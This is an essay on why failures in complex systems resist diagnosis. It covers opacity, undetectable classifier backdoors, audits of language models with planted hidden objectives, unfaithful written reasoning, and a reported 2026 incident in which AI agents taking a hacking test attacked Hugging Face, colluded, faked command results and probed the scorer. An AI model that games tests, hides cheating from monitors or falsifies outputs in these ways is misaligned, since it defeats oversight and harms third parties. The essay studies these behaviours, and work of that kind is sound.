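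Some faults disappear when people look for them. Suppose two parts of a program share a counter. Each part reads the number, adds 1 and writes the result back. If both read 5 before either writes, the counter ends at 6 when it should be 7. A programmer who suspects this may attach a debugging tool, but the tool slows one part down, the two no longer overlap, and the counter is correct every time. Programmers call this kind of fault a heisenbug, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Anthropic's compiler fault also depended partly on whether debugging tools were on.

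One remedy is to leave the instruments in place permanently, so that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is investigating. The usual instrument is a log, and programmers have to decide in advance what to record. He et al. explain that too much logging slows the program and buries useful lines among irrelevant ones, while too little may leave investigators unable to reconstruct what the program did. If the fault is a heisenbug, adding the missing log line afterwards can make it disappear.

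### Planted faults that nobody can detect

Accidental faults may be hard to find, but a fault can also be hidden deliberately. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier could plant a fault, or backdoor, that no feasible inspection would reveal. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "reject".

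One method of planting a fault works with any classifier. The supplier adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. With the key, he can slightly change any application so that it carries a valid signature, and the classifier then gives the answer he wants. A buyer who tests the classifier by sending it applications would have to forge a signature to trigger the fault, which cryptographers believe would take an impossible amount of computing. But a buyer who could read the program might notice the signature check.

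Another of their methods works even against a buyer who has the complete classifier and its training data. The proof covers only certain simple training methods, which start from a set of random numbers. The supplier replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that nobody can distinguish the result from an honestly trained classifier in a feasible time, provided a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers think.

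If the supplier later uses the backdoor, someone may notice a bad loan. The loan would be only weak evidence of a backdoor, because classifiers without one also sometimes change their answers after tiny changes to the input.

The theorem depends on assumptions that most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved. It concerns a fault that someone designed to be undetectable, so it is not evidence that accidental faults are equally well hidden. A buyer can also choose the random numbers and run the training herself, which avoids the problem without having to detect the fault.

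Still, the result adds to the four meanings of "no human can diagnose it". Unlike the engineers of the silent space probe, the buyer may have all the evidence she needs, but neither she nor any machine could process it in time. A faster computer or a cleverer program would help only if it could break the cryptography.

### AI agents as diagnosticians

Most failures have no such protection, and many are hard to diagnose because there is so much evidence. Engineers used to write rules by hand to pick out suspicious lines in a log. This no longer works well, according to He and colleagues, in large systems where programmers may add or change hundreds of logging statements a month and the people maintaining the rules often don't know why a line is there. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and search data by themselves, might cope better.

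Language models did poorly at first on OpenRCA, a 2025 test of diagnosing software failures. Junjielong Xu and colleagues collected 335 failures from three companies' software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs and other measurements. The model had to identify the root cause, for example by naming the faulty component, the time the trouble began or the reason. The best entry, Claude 3.5 working through an agent that the researchers had designed for the task, solved 38 cases (11.34%).

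In ITBench, Saurabh Jha and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into a running system and had agents investigate it. The first version had 94 scenarios from three areas of computer operations. In the area that covers outages, agents using leading models of the time resolved 13.8% of the scenarios.

AI models have improved a great deal since both scores were recorded. Opus 4.7 spotted the deletion fault in Claude Code, but only after engineers had found the faulty code and shown it to the model. The agents in OpenRCA, by contrast, had to work out where to look in gigabytes of data.

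Even a perfect score on such tests can show only that a machine is faster or cheaper than human experts, not that it can diagnose failures they cannot. The testers can mark an answer only if they already know the cause, either because people worked it out or because the testers introduced the fault themselves. To demonstrate that it can diagnose what experts cannot, the machine would have to explain a failure that nobody had explained before and predict a repair that then worked.

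Naming the right component locates a fault but does not explain the failure. An agent might identify a server as the cause because its measurements changed first, without establishing how that server's problem affected users. This may be enough for someone who only wants to restart the right machine. It would not have helped much with the ground stop, where investigators located the problem within hours but could not explain it.

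Another approach is to have the AI build a model of the system and leave the reasoning to ordinary software. In *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2025) used a language model to turn documents for a nuclear plant's auxiliary feedwater system into a diagram of the system's goals, the functions that serve each goal and the components that each function needs. Software then applied fixed rules to trace the effects of a broken component up the diagram, or to work down from a goal to the parts it depends on. They report an accuracy of more than 90% in key elements.

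In August 2026, the same team applied the method to a larger system, which had injected cooling water into a reactor that has since closed. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026) reports that the AI produced consistent models when the team repeated the process. This could remove a serious practical obstacle, since experts have usually had to build such models by hand. But the fixed rules will give equally confident diagnoses whether the diagram is right or wrong. If the AI leaves out a connection, every diagnosis that depends on it may be wrong, so the researchers want experts to check the model before anyone relies on it.

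### Who checks the machine that checks

Asimov's officials could not tell whether to trust a Machine's answer about its own mistake, and a second machine would have helped only if they could judge that one. If people cannot judge any of the machines in a series of checkers, a longer series is not obviously better.

The regress can end early if people can check an explanation they could not have found themselves. Suppose a program reports that M2 and M3 are faulty and are giving 4 and 8. An engineer can confirm with two additions that this fits the readings, then measure the two wires. She doesn't need to know how the program reached its answer. Similarly, once Steve had explained the Tuesday fault, anyone with a similar printer and a saved print file could have repeated his test in a few minutes.

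Checking is not always this quick. Liberatore and Schaerf (2015) point out that verifying even one explanation means checking both that it is consistent with everything else known about the system and that the observations follow from it. In a large system, both steps can take a lot of computing, though finding an explanation also requires searching among the alternatives.

A successful check also shows only that an explanation fits. All four minimal candidates for the circuit would pass the engineer's arithmetic, and she would need another measurement to choose between them. If the only possible test is a repair and the fault is intermittent, she may have to wait months for the result. Byerley could not rerun the world economy with one Machine corrected.

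Another option is to use a checker that other people have built in a different way. Suppose two machines each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faults will get past both. If the second machine misses half of the faults that the first one misses, 5% will get past both, so adding the second machine helps much less.

Independence is hard to achieve even when people try. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program. In a million tests, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Some parts of the problem were difficult, and different people got them wrong. AI models that have learned from much the same text could easily share mistakes in the same way. Asimov's four Machines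 were far from independent because they relied on one another's results.

Researchers can measure how reliable a checker is by giving it faults they planted themselves, including objectives hidden in a trained AI model. A good result is evidence that the checker can find similar faults, but much weaker evidence that it can find kinds of fault nobody thought to plant.

The series can also end with a checker simple enough for people to understand completely. A complicated program may search for an explanation by any method, provided it writes out each step of its argument in a form that a short program can verify. People then need to trust only the short program. Marandi and colleagues' fixed rules are similar, because an engineer can follow them by hand from a broken component to the function it stops.

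This makes the reasoning trustworthy, but the model it starts from may still be wrong. At Three Mile Island, the valves on the backup pipes were supposed to be open, so a diagram drawn from the documents would presumably have shown them as open. They were actually closed, and somebody had to look to find that out.

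## Opacity: systems that can be inspected but not understood

A system is opaque to an observer who cannot follow its workings, even if nobody is hiding them. An engineer can read every number in a trained AI model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, any engineer who looked at the closed valves could have understood the problem at once, because engineers know what a valve does.

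### Opaque to whom?

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). If a bank's computer refuses somebody a loan, the bank may keep the program secret. If the bank publishes it, the applicant may not have the training to read it. And if the program learned its rules from data, even the bank's engineers may be unable to explain the refusal, because the program combines a great many variables in ways that don't resemble human reasoning. Publishing the program would end the secrecy, and the applicant could hire an expert to read the code, but neither would help the engineers. Only this third kind of opacity could justify saying that no human can diagnose a failure.

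*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity more strictly. A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result can be trusted. It is "essentially" opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

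Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers on AI sometimes treat opacity as a property of the system and sometimes as a situation that people are in. Under Humphreys' definition, it is a relation between a system and an observer, and it can change. The Tuesday printing fault was opaque to everyone in the discussion thread until Steve worked it out. Even essential opacity depends on the observer, because a machine might be able to follow a process that no human could, given human memory and lifespans. Essential opacity therefore fits the claim that people cannot diagnose a failure without machine help better than the claim that nobody could diagnose it at all.

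The word "all" makes the definition very demanding unless "relevant" narrows it. Humphreys allows that relevance varies between people, since one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds trivial. For diagnosis, the relevant elements are presumably those that help an investigator choose between explanations. The engineer with the five-part circuit could show that M1 was faulty without knowing what had gone wrong inside it.

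Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque because they are too fast and too complex for anyone to reproduce or understand. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel replies that speed isn't the difficulty, because a programmer can examine the code and the logs afterwards, even though the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow. Length is a more serious obstacle, since checking some programs line by line would take longer than a human lifetime. She adds that even somebody who had checked every line might not understand how the steps worked together or how much each contributed to the result.

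### Rules, code and a particular run

Creel divides the knowledge an investigator might need into three kinds. Functional transparency means knowing what rules a program follows, structural transparency means knowing how its code carries them out, and run transparency means knowing what happened on one particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Having one doesn't guarantee having another.

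Climate models often lack functional transparency. Scientists build them from smaller models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and add patches to make the pieces work together. The only scientific justification for such a patch is that the model breaks without it. The patches can change what the whole model calculates, so it may not follow the theory it appears to follow.

Cosmologists had the opposite problem with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They knew which equations the packages were meant to solve, but didn't know that the code contained mistakes. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found the mistakes by running the same model in both packages and comparing the results. The comparison worked because the packages were written separately, in different programming languages.

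Knowing the rules and the code is not enough to diagnose a fault in a particular run. Cosmic rays can change stored data in telescopes on high-altitude balloons, and reading the code will not reveal this. Reading the code could not reveal the fault in Facebook's processor either.

This division also explains how Anthropic could diagnose the three faults that degraded Claude in 2025 without understanding Claude itself. The faults were in the servers and software that ran the model, so the engineers needed to know about the code and the particular runs, not the rules the model had learned.

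### Secrecy, unpredictability and size

People often call a system opaque when it is really secret, unpredictable or just very large. Three examples show the difference.

Meta has published all 405 billion parameters of its largest Llama 3 model. Parameters are the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. Anyone with enough computing power can download them, run the model and record every step of its calculation. The model is still opaque, because that record doesn't show what rules the parameters encode.

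A weather model can be unpredictable without being opaque. In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a very simple model of air heated from below:

d*x*/d*t* = σ(*y* − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *x*(ρ − *z*) − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − β*z*

Here *x* measures how fast the air circulates, while *y* and *z* describe how its temperature varies from place to place. Lorenz set the constants at σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. With these values, a small error in the starting measurements grows about tenfold every 2.5 units of the model's time. If the measurements are accurate to one part in a million, the forecast becomes useless after roughly 15 units. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would keep it useful only until about 23 units.

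But a forecaster who gets the wrong answer from this model can explain why by putting a corrected measurement into the equations, running them again and seeing the forecast change. Real weather models are much larger and may contain patches like those in climate models, so they can be opaque as well as unpredictable. A system can also be opaque but predictable. If a network has correctly recognised cats in 9,999 of 10,000 photographs, its next answer is easy to predict, even if nobody knows how it tells a cat from a fox.

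Size makes a system hard to understand only when its parts do different things or affect one another. Suppose a program adds up a billion invoices. A person checking one addition every second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years, but anyone who understands one addition understands them all. If a second computer gets a different total because it misread one invoice, an engineer can compare the subtotals for each half of the list, then for each half of the half that disagrees, and so on, until they find the invoice within 30 rounds. If every addition counted as a relevant element, Humphreys' definition would make this program essentially opaque, which seems wrong.

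### Why a trained network resists diagnosis

Programmers write the code that trains a neural network, but not the rules the network ends up following. Training usually starts with random parameters. The program gives the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. No one chooses the final parameters, and usually no one could say why a given parameter has the value it does.

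This removes the starting point for the kind of diagnosis de Kleer and Williams described. Their engineer knew that M1 was supposed to multiply 3 by 2, so she could recognise 4 as a wrong result. No document specifies what the seven-millionth parameter of a network is supposed to be. People can still recognise a failure, because they know what they want from the network as a whole, but they can't look for the part that departs from its design, because the parts were not individually designed.

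Often the training procedure works correctly and the fault is in the examples. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and Rich Caruana and colleagues described the results in 2015. One model, whose rules were written in words, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have killed people. A neural network trained on the same records made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same thing about asthma, or something worse that nobody had thought to look for.

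A network's behaviour also usually depends on many parameters at once, so testing them separately is misleading. Suppose a network answers "yes" when a total exceeds 10, and three of its units each contribute 6, for a total of 18. If an engineer switches off any one unit, the total is 12 and the answer is still "yes", so she may conclude that none of the three matters. The answer changes only if she switches off at least two together. A model the size of Llama 3 has about 8 × 10²² pairs of parameters, which is too many to test.

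The same units also contribute to many unrelated behaviours, so an engineer who changes parameters that help produce a bad answer may damage good answers to other questions. In the circuit, replacing M1 could affect only the parts that used its result, and the diagram showed which parts those were.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often create this problem for themselves. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that designers should, from the start, use models that people can read.

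Many researchers instead build an opaque model and add a second program to explain it. Creel describes one such program, LIME, which fits a simple formula to the opaque model's predictions. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the original model perfectly, people could use the explanation and throw the original away.

She also denies that accuracy generally requires opacity, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age or blood pressure. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The company that sells COMPAS keeps the program's workings secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a three-rule model that is about as accurate. It predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to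 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest in that period for everyone else.

Rudin argues that many different models often perform about equally well on the same data, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This is a reason to look for a readable model, though the search may fail. Caruana and his colleagues' newer pneumonia model was readable and about as accurate as the best opaque ones, and doctors could see the effect of asthma in it and remove that effect.

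One reply is that people can read a model and still miss its most important fault. Courts' risk scores often rely on arrest records, and Creel points out that these are biased if the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same offence. Somebody could fully understand Rudin's three rules without learning this, because the bias comes from how the police collected the data. But a critic can at least see from the rules which data to question.

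A more serious reply is that Rudin's examples involve short lists of facts. Nobody has found a readable model that can translate novels or write computer programs as well as a large neural network. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that explain an answer by showing similar parts of other images, such as the beak of a known bird. But a trained network still determines which parts are similar.

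Others reply that a good record can justify using an opaque system, as it does for medicines whose mechanism doctors don't fully understand. But establishing such a record requires somebody to notice the system's mistakes. At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, about 600 million collisions happen every second and the equipment keeps only about 100. According to Creel, physicists have considered using neural networks to help choose which to keep, and some of their colleagues called the idea "a nightmare". If the network discarded the evidence for an unknown particle, it would leave no data from which anyone could discover the mistake.

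Rudin's objection is strong for decisions about loans, bail and many medical risks, but it doesn't much help someone who has to diagnose a language model, because no readable substitute for one exists.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

Researchers have therefore tried to interpret the opaque models that people already use, and have tested their methods by planting hidden objectives in models for other people to find.

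Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies often train a language model with the help of a second program, a reward model, which scores its answers. The researchers gave a language model invented documents about the supposed weaknesses of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these weaknesses and to avoid admitting it. The finished model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited some weaknesses that were in the documents but not in the later training, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

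Four teams had three days to find the model's objective. Three could examine its parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions and read its answers. The first three teams found the objective, one in about 90 minutes, but the fourth did not.

Some of the successful teams questioned the model in unusual ways, and some searched the training data. They also had a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate the overlapping activity inside a model into "features", each of which responds to one recognisable subject. An investigator has a clue if the same feature becomes active whenever a text mentions reward models and also when the model is writing a recipe.

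The result shows that people can sometimes diagnose a large opaque model. But the training data contained documents that described the weaknesses in plain English, so an investigator who found the right documents could read much of the answer. If an objective arose by accident, the training data would probably contain no such documents. Outsiders also rarely see a company's training data. Meta did not publish the full data for Llama 3, so its users have less access than the successful teams had but more than the unsuccessful team.

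*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a larger test. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. None of the models reveals its hidden behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent investigated them with a set of tools that the researchers could vary.

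The most effective tools used other AI models to write many different questions for the suspect model, so the investigator did best by questioning the model from outside rather than reading its internal workings. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour itself. More thorough training against confession also made models harder to audit.

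This suggests that the 2025 game was an easy case, since Marks and his colleagues had used invented documents. In both studies, the investigators also knew there was something to find. An engineer examining an ordinary model doesn't know whether it has a fault, so a failed search may mean either that the model is sound or that the method is too weak. Someone using the cryptographic methods of Goldwasser and her colleagues could hide a fault even better.

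In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published research on "verbalizable representations", the parts of a model's internal state that it can put into words. Investigators could ask about these in ordinary language, but they would still need another way to check the answers, because researchers can train models not to confess.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An investigator can read this reasoning in English, but its value for understanding the model depends on whether it describes the calculation that produced the answer.

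Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, and looked for cases in which the hint changed a model's choice and so was evidently part of the cause. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

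Developers can also spoil this evidence by acting on it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model could often catch a model cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. When they penalised the first model for writing about cheating, it learned to leave the cheating out of its reasoning but often continued to cheat. A company that penalises such reasoning may therefore get better-looking transcripts that reveal less about the model's behaviour.

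These experiments used older models, and newer ones may not have the same weaknesses, but there is little reason to assume that they have improved. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

### Explaining the Hugging Face attack

Written reasoning was the main evidence about a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried it out while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI searched the agents' records for traces of the intrusion, including references to Hugging Face's internal systems, and gave matching transcripts to outside investigators.

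That located the source of the attack but did not explain why agents that were supposed to be taking a test had attacked another company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to explain this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

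The investigators found that many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The makers of ExploitGym estimate that they unintentionally made the task impossible for 30 to 40% of its target programs. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), within four hours the agents found a way to produce the answers that the test required. But they had read a paper about the test, and they wrote that its automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. Much of what they did next was an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

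OpenAI had not included any such check, and the agents would have passed if they had simply submitted their answers. An investigator who knew only how the real scorer worked would have found their behaviour senseless. The written reasoning supplied a part of the explanation that inspecting the test could not have provided.

METR also looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI model classified the motives in their reasoning into seven categories, and the average agent had between three and four. The model found an interest in information about the scorer or access to it in 97 agents, in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and in shared computers or passwords in 66. The reasoning of 21 agents mentioned helping other agents. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60.

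These figures describe what the agents wrote, which may differ from what caused their behaviour. Many wrote that the attack was outside their instructions. One added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This might be the cause of its decision, or a justification for something it would have done anyway. To find out, an investigator could tell the same agent how the scorer really worked, or give it a task it could complete, then run it again and see whether it still joined. Steve tested his explanation of the printing fault in much the same way. METR could not run this test on the internal model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the attack.

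There was also too much evidence for one person to read. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. If the average was only two million, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than sixty years of full-time work to read all the transcripts once. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 worth of computing. The problem is size, as with the billion invoices, but here no simple rule lets one transcript represent the rest.

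GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used as the reader, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, with about 5% of the activity. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand, but the model had produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

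Some of the evidence was also unreliable. At least 96 transcripts contained false command results that the agents had produced while testing ways to mislead the scorer. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but more successful ones would have been harder to find.

The investigation's agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher suggested that the agents may have treated messages from one another as instructions because OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in some situations. The team could not test this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says a complete investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would remove the cause. METR thinks such work could take weeks or months.

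The investigators could therefore say what the agents were trying to do and identify a false belief and impossible tasks as likely conditions for the attack, but they could not tell which change would have prevented it. Removing the impossible tasks might have been enough, or the same agents might have found another reason to cheat in a different test.

### AI that helps to build AI

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the computer scientist Robert West argued in an editorial in *Science* (2026) that people may have only a limited time to keep AI intelligible. Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, quotes their warning that without sustained work people may depend on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". Horvitz and West also describe a growing imbalance in which AI systems may learn more about what people want, and the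 fears and needs behind it, while people find the systems harder to follow. A system trained to win approval might then give someone diagnosing a failure whatever explanation that person was most likely to accept.

Pettersen thinks that complete technical transparency is probably out of reach, and suggests a more modest standard in which people can find out what information a system used, what its designers trained it to optimise, how uncertain its answer is and who is responsible for any harm. These are useful questions, and a company that refused to answer them would add secrecy to opacity. But a system may learn to pursue something other than what its designers trained it to optimise. The designers of the pneumonia network could have said what they trained it to optimise, but they still would not have known whether it had learned to predict better outcomes for patients with asthma.

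The imbalance could grow faster if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work.

This resembles the ten design steps behind Asimov's Machines, but Anthropic's staff can still read the code, the training data and the records of experiments, including those that Claude produced, and they can stop a project they don't understand. Silver's staff seem to have had nothing between one brain and the next that they could read.

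Anthropic's position is worse in another respect. Silver's mathematicians presumably understood the first brain and lost that understanding over the later rounds. Neural networks are opaque from the first round, because training makes them so even when people write every line of the training code. But people could always understand the process around the network, such as how engineers chose the data and decided which experiments to trust. If Claude takes over more of these decisions, investigators will increasingly depend on its account of why it made them.

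The 26% figure shows how this can happen. Anthropic produced it by using its own models to judge how much of the work Claude had led. Anyone checking it would have to re-examine the work or decide how far to trust those models.

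## Specialisation and the loss of diagnostic skill

People relied on work they had not checked long before AI models produced any of it. A network engineer trusts the people who designed the processor, who in turn trust the people who wrote their design software. If a failure involves several of these fields, each specialist may understand only part of the explanation.

Sometimes no single person can diagnose a failure, either because the necessary knowledge is divided among many people or because it has been lost. One way to tell which is to imagine putting everyone who works on the system in one room with unlimited time. If they could diagnose the failure together, the knowledge was only divided; otherwise, it has been lost or nobody ever had it. People can combine divided knowledge by talking to each other, but they have to rediscover lost knowledge.

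### Experts who cannot check one another

In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that experts constantly rely on claims they cannot check, and that this is usually rational. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment took more skills and years of work than any one person has, and many of the physicists would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper. Hardwig thought that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the group knew the result and no single physicist did.

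Trusting other specialists is sensible while everything works, because a physicist who checked everything would never finish the experiment. Trust is less helpful after a failure, when something that somebody trusted may have turned out to be false and an expert who cannot check the others' work cannot identify it. The technician in Arkansas knew how to install a router, but not that the fibre line was defective.

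As a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, which the economist Benjamin Jones called the "burden of knowledge". They respond by studying for longer, or by specialising more narrowly and working with others. In a 2009 paper, Jones looked for these effects in US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Each decade, inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the average team grew by about 17%. Inventors also became less likely to switch between technical fields. Patents record invention rather than repair, so this is indirect evidence about diagnosis. But the burden on people who maintain old systems may well be heavier, because they have to learn the new technology without forgetting the old.

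Specialisation can divide data as well as knowledge. *Data in context* (Müller, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) describes an operator whose machine packages chocolate bars and often stops. The cause may lie in the moulding unit earlier on the line, the shape of the bars, the wrapping material or the conditions in the room. Operators usually receive no data about the earlier steps, so even one who knows her own machine perfectly could adjust the wrong thing.

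A narrow view can also produce false explanations. Müller and colleagues point out that the operator might look for misshapen bars only after the machine stops. If she finds some, she may blame them for the stoppage, although just as many could be passing through while the machine runs well.

### Whether an organisation can understand what no member does

Suppose a hospital's computers keep double-booking an operating theatre. The nurse knows that staff reserve a theatre by leaving a booking screen open. The network engineer knows that the network drops any connection that has been idle for ten minutes. The programmer knows that a dropped connection releases the booking without changing what the screen shows. Together they can make a diagnosis that none of them could have made alone, one that explains the double-bookings and implies that a longer time limit would reduce them.

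None of them has to be able to check what the other two know, but somebody has to put the three facts together. That person understands the explanation in outline but has to take most of it on trust. So an organisation can understand a failure in more depth than any of its members does, but it is hard to see how it could diagnose one if nobody understood how the facts fit together.

Anyone who combines several specialists' knowledge to diagnose a failure has to know whom to ask. Psychologists call a group's knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory". In an experiment published in 1995, Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote taught people to assemble a radio and later had them do it in groups of three. Groups that had trained together made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately. In later work, Moreland and his colleagues trained people in groups and then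 moved them into new ones, and most of the advantage disappeared. People still knew how to build a radio, but they no longer knew who in their group was good at which part. A company that reorganises its teams may therefore become worse at diagnosis even if every employee stays.

A customer's program in Microsoft's cloud may depend on a virtual machine, the physical computer beneath it, a remote storage service and several layers of network, and different teams look after them. *Scouts* (2020), by Jiaqi Gao and colleagues at Microsoft and several universities, reported that diagnosis could take ten times as long when an incident went to the wrong team.

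Some of that difference probably comes from the incidents themselves, since an obscure fault is harder both to send to the right team and to diagnose. But sending an incident to the wrong team also causes delay, because each team has to check that its own part is working before it passes the incident on. If ten teams each needed an hour and the incident went to them in random order, it would reach the right team after four and a half hours on average.

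Gao and colleagues thought that no single team or program could learn enough about the whole cloud to direct every incident to the right team. They proposed giving each team a program, called a Scout, that uses the team's monitoring data to predict whether the team is responsible for an incident. The Scout for the physical network reduced the time needed to deal with 65% of the misdirected incidents in their data.

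This works when an incident belongs to some team. If the fault lies in an interaction between parts, every Scout might correctly find no fault in its own part and reject the incident, much as each of the FAA's suppliers could defend its own product.

Karan Luniya, an engineer at the delivery company DoorDash, is stricter. He thinks a system is confusing, not resilient, if a company has to page five people to find out what broke, according to WFTV's *Software outages disrupt hospitals, airlines and more*. Needing fewer people is a reasonable goal for designers, but the hospital needed three for a fairly simple fault. In an existing system, it may matter more whether the first person on call knows whom to page.

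### Knowledge that leaves with its owners

The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that some knowledge cannot outlast the people who have it. In "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), he argued that the most important product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads. By this he meant their ability to explain why each part of the program is as it is, answer questions about it, and see how a new requirement would fit. He thought they could not write this theory down completely, because nobody can list in advance every similarity between a future problem and the ones the program already solves.

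One of Naur's examples was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it at each site and diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and their notes on the program. Programmers elsewhere had the full documentation and training from the supplier, but they regularly ran into trouble that the original group could clear up with a brief explanation.

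Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running. A new team can revive the program only by rebuilding that theory. He thought the documents and code would not be enough for this, and that a new team might do better to discard the old program and solve the original problem from scratch.

Naur's claim is probably too pessimistic. Steve found the Tuesday fault without help from anyone who wrote "file", OpenOffice or the printer driver, and people often repair programs written by strangers. But Steve needed to understand only one short path through the programs. Naur's claim is more convincing for changes that depend on a program's overall design.

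The United States had to relearn how to make a nuclear-weapon material code-named Fogbank, whose composition is secret. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish old warheads that contained it, the original facility was gone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2009 that the plant had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment and delayed the first refurbished warhead by at least a year.

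Engineers built a new facility and tried to reproduce the 1980s process for making Fogbank, a warhead material, but it did not come out right. According to an account from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, they eventually traced the problem to an impurity. One of the original raw materials had contained it, but the modern process removed it. The people who first made Fogbank had not known that the impurity mattered.

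Fogbank is therefore only partly a case of lost knowledge. Even if every retired worker had come back, none could have named the cause, although they might have remembered where the raw material came from. The cotton buyers in Asimov's story had a similar skill, because they could judge the cotton without knowing what they were testing. Fogbank also shows that people can recover from such a loss. The engineers had old samples to compare with the new ones and could make another batch and test it, which the operators of a national network often can't do.

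### Automation and the practice it removes

People can also lose knowledge while staying in the same job. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automating a plant could weaken the skills of the operators who were supposed to take over when the automation failed.

Her argument begins with designers who consider people unreliable and so automate as much as they can. This leaves the operators with the tasks that the designers found too hard to automate, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

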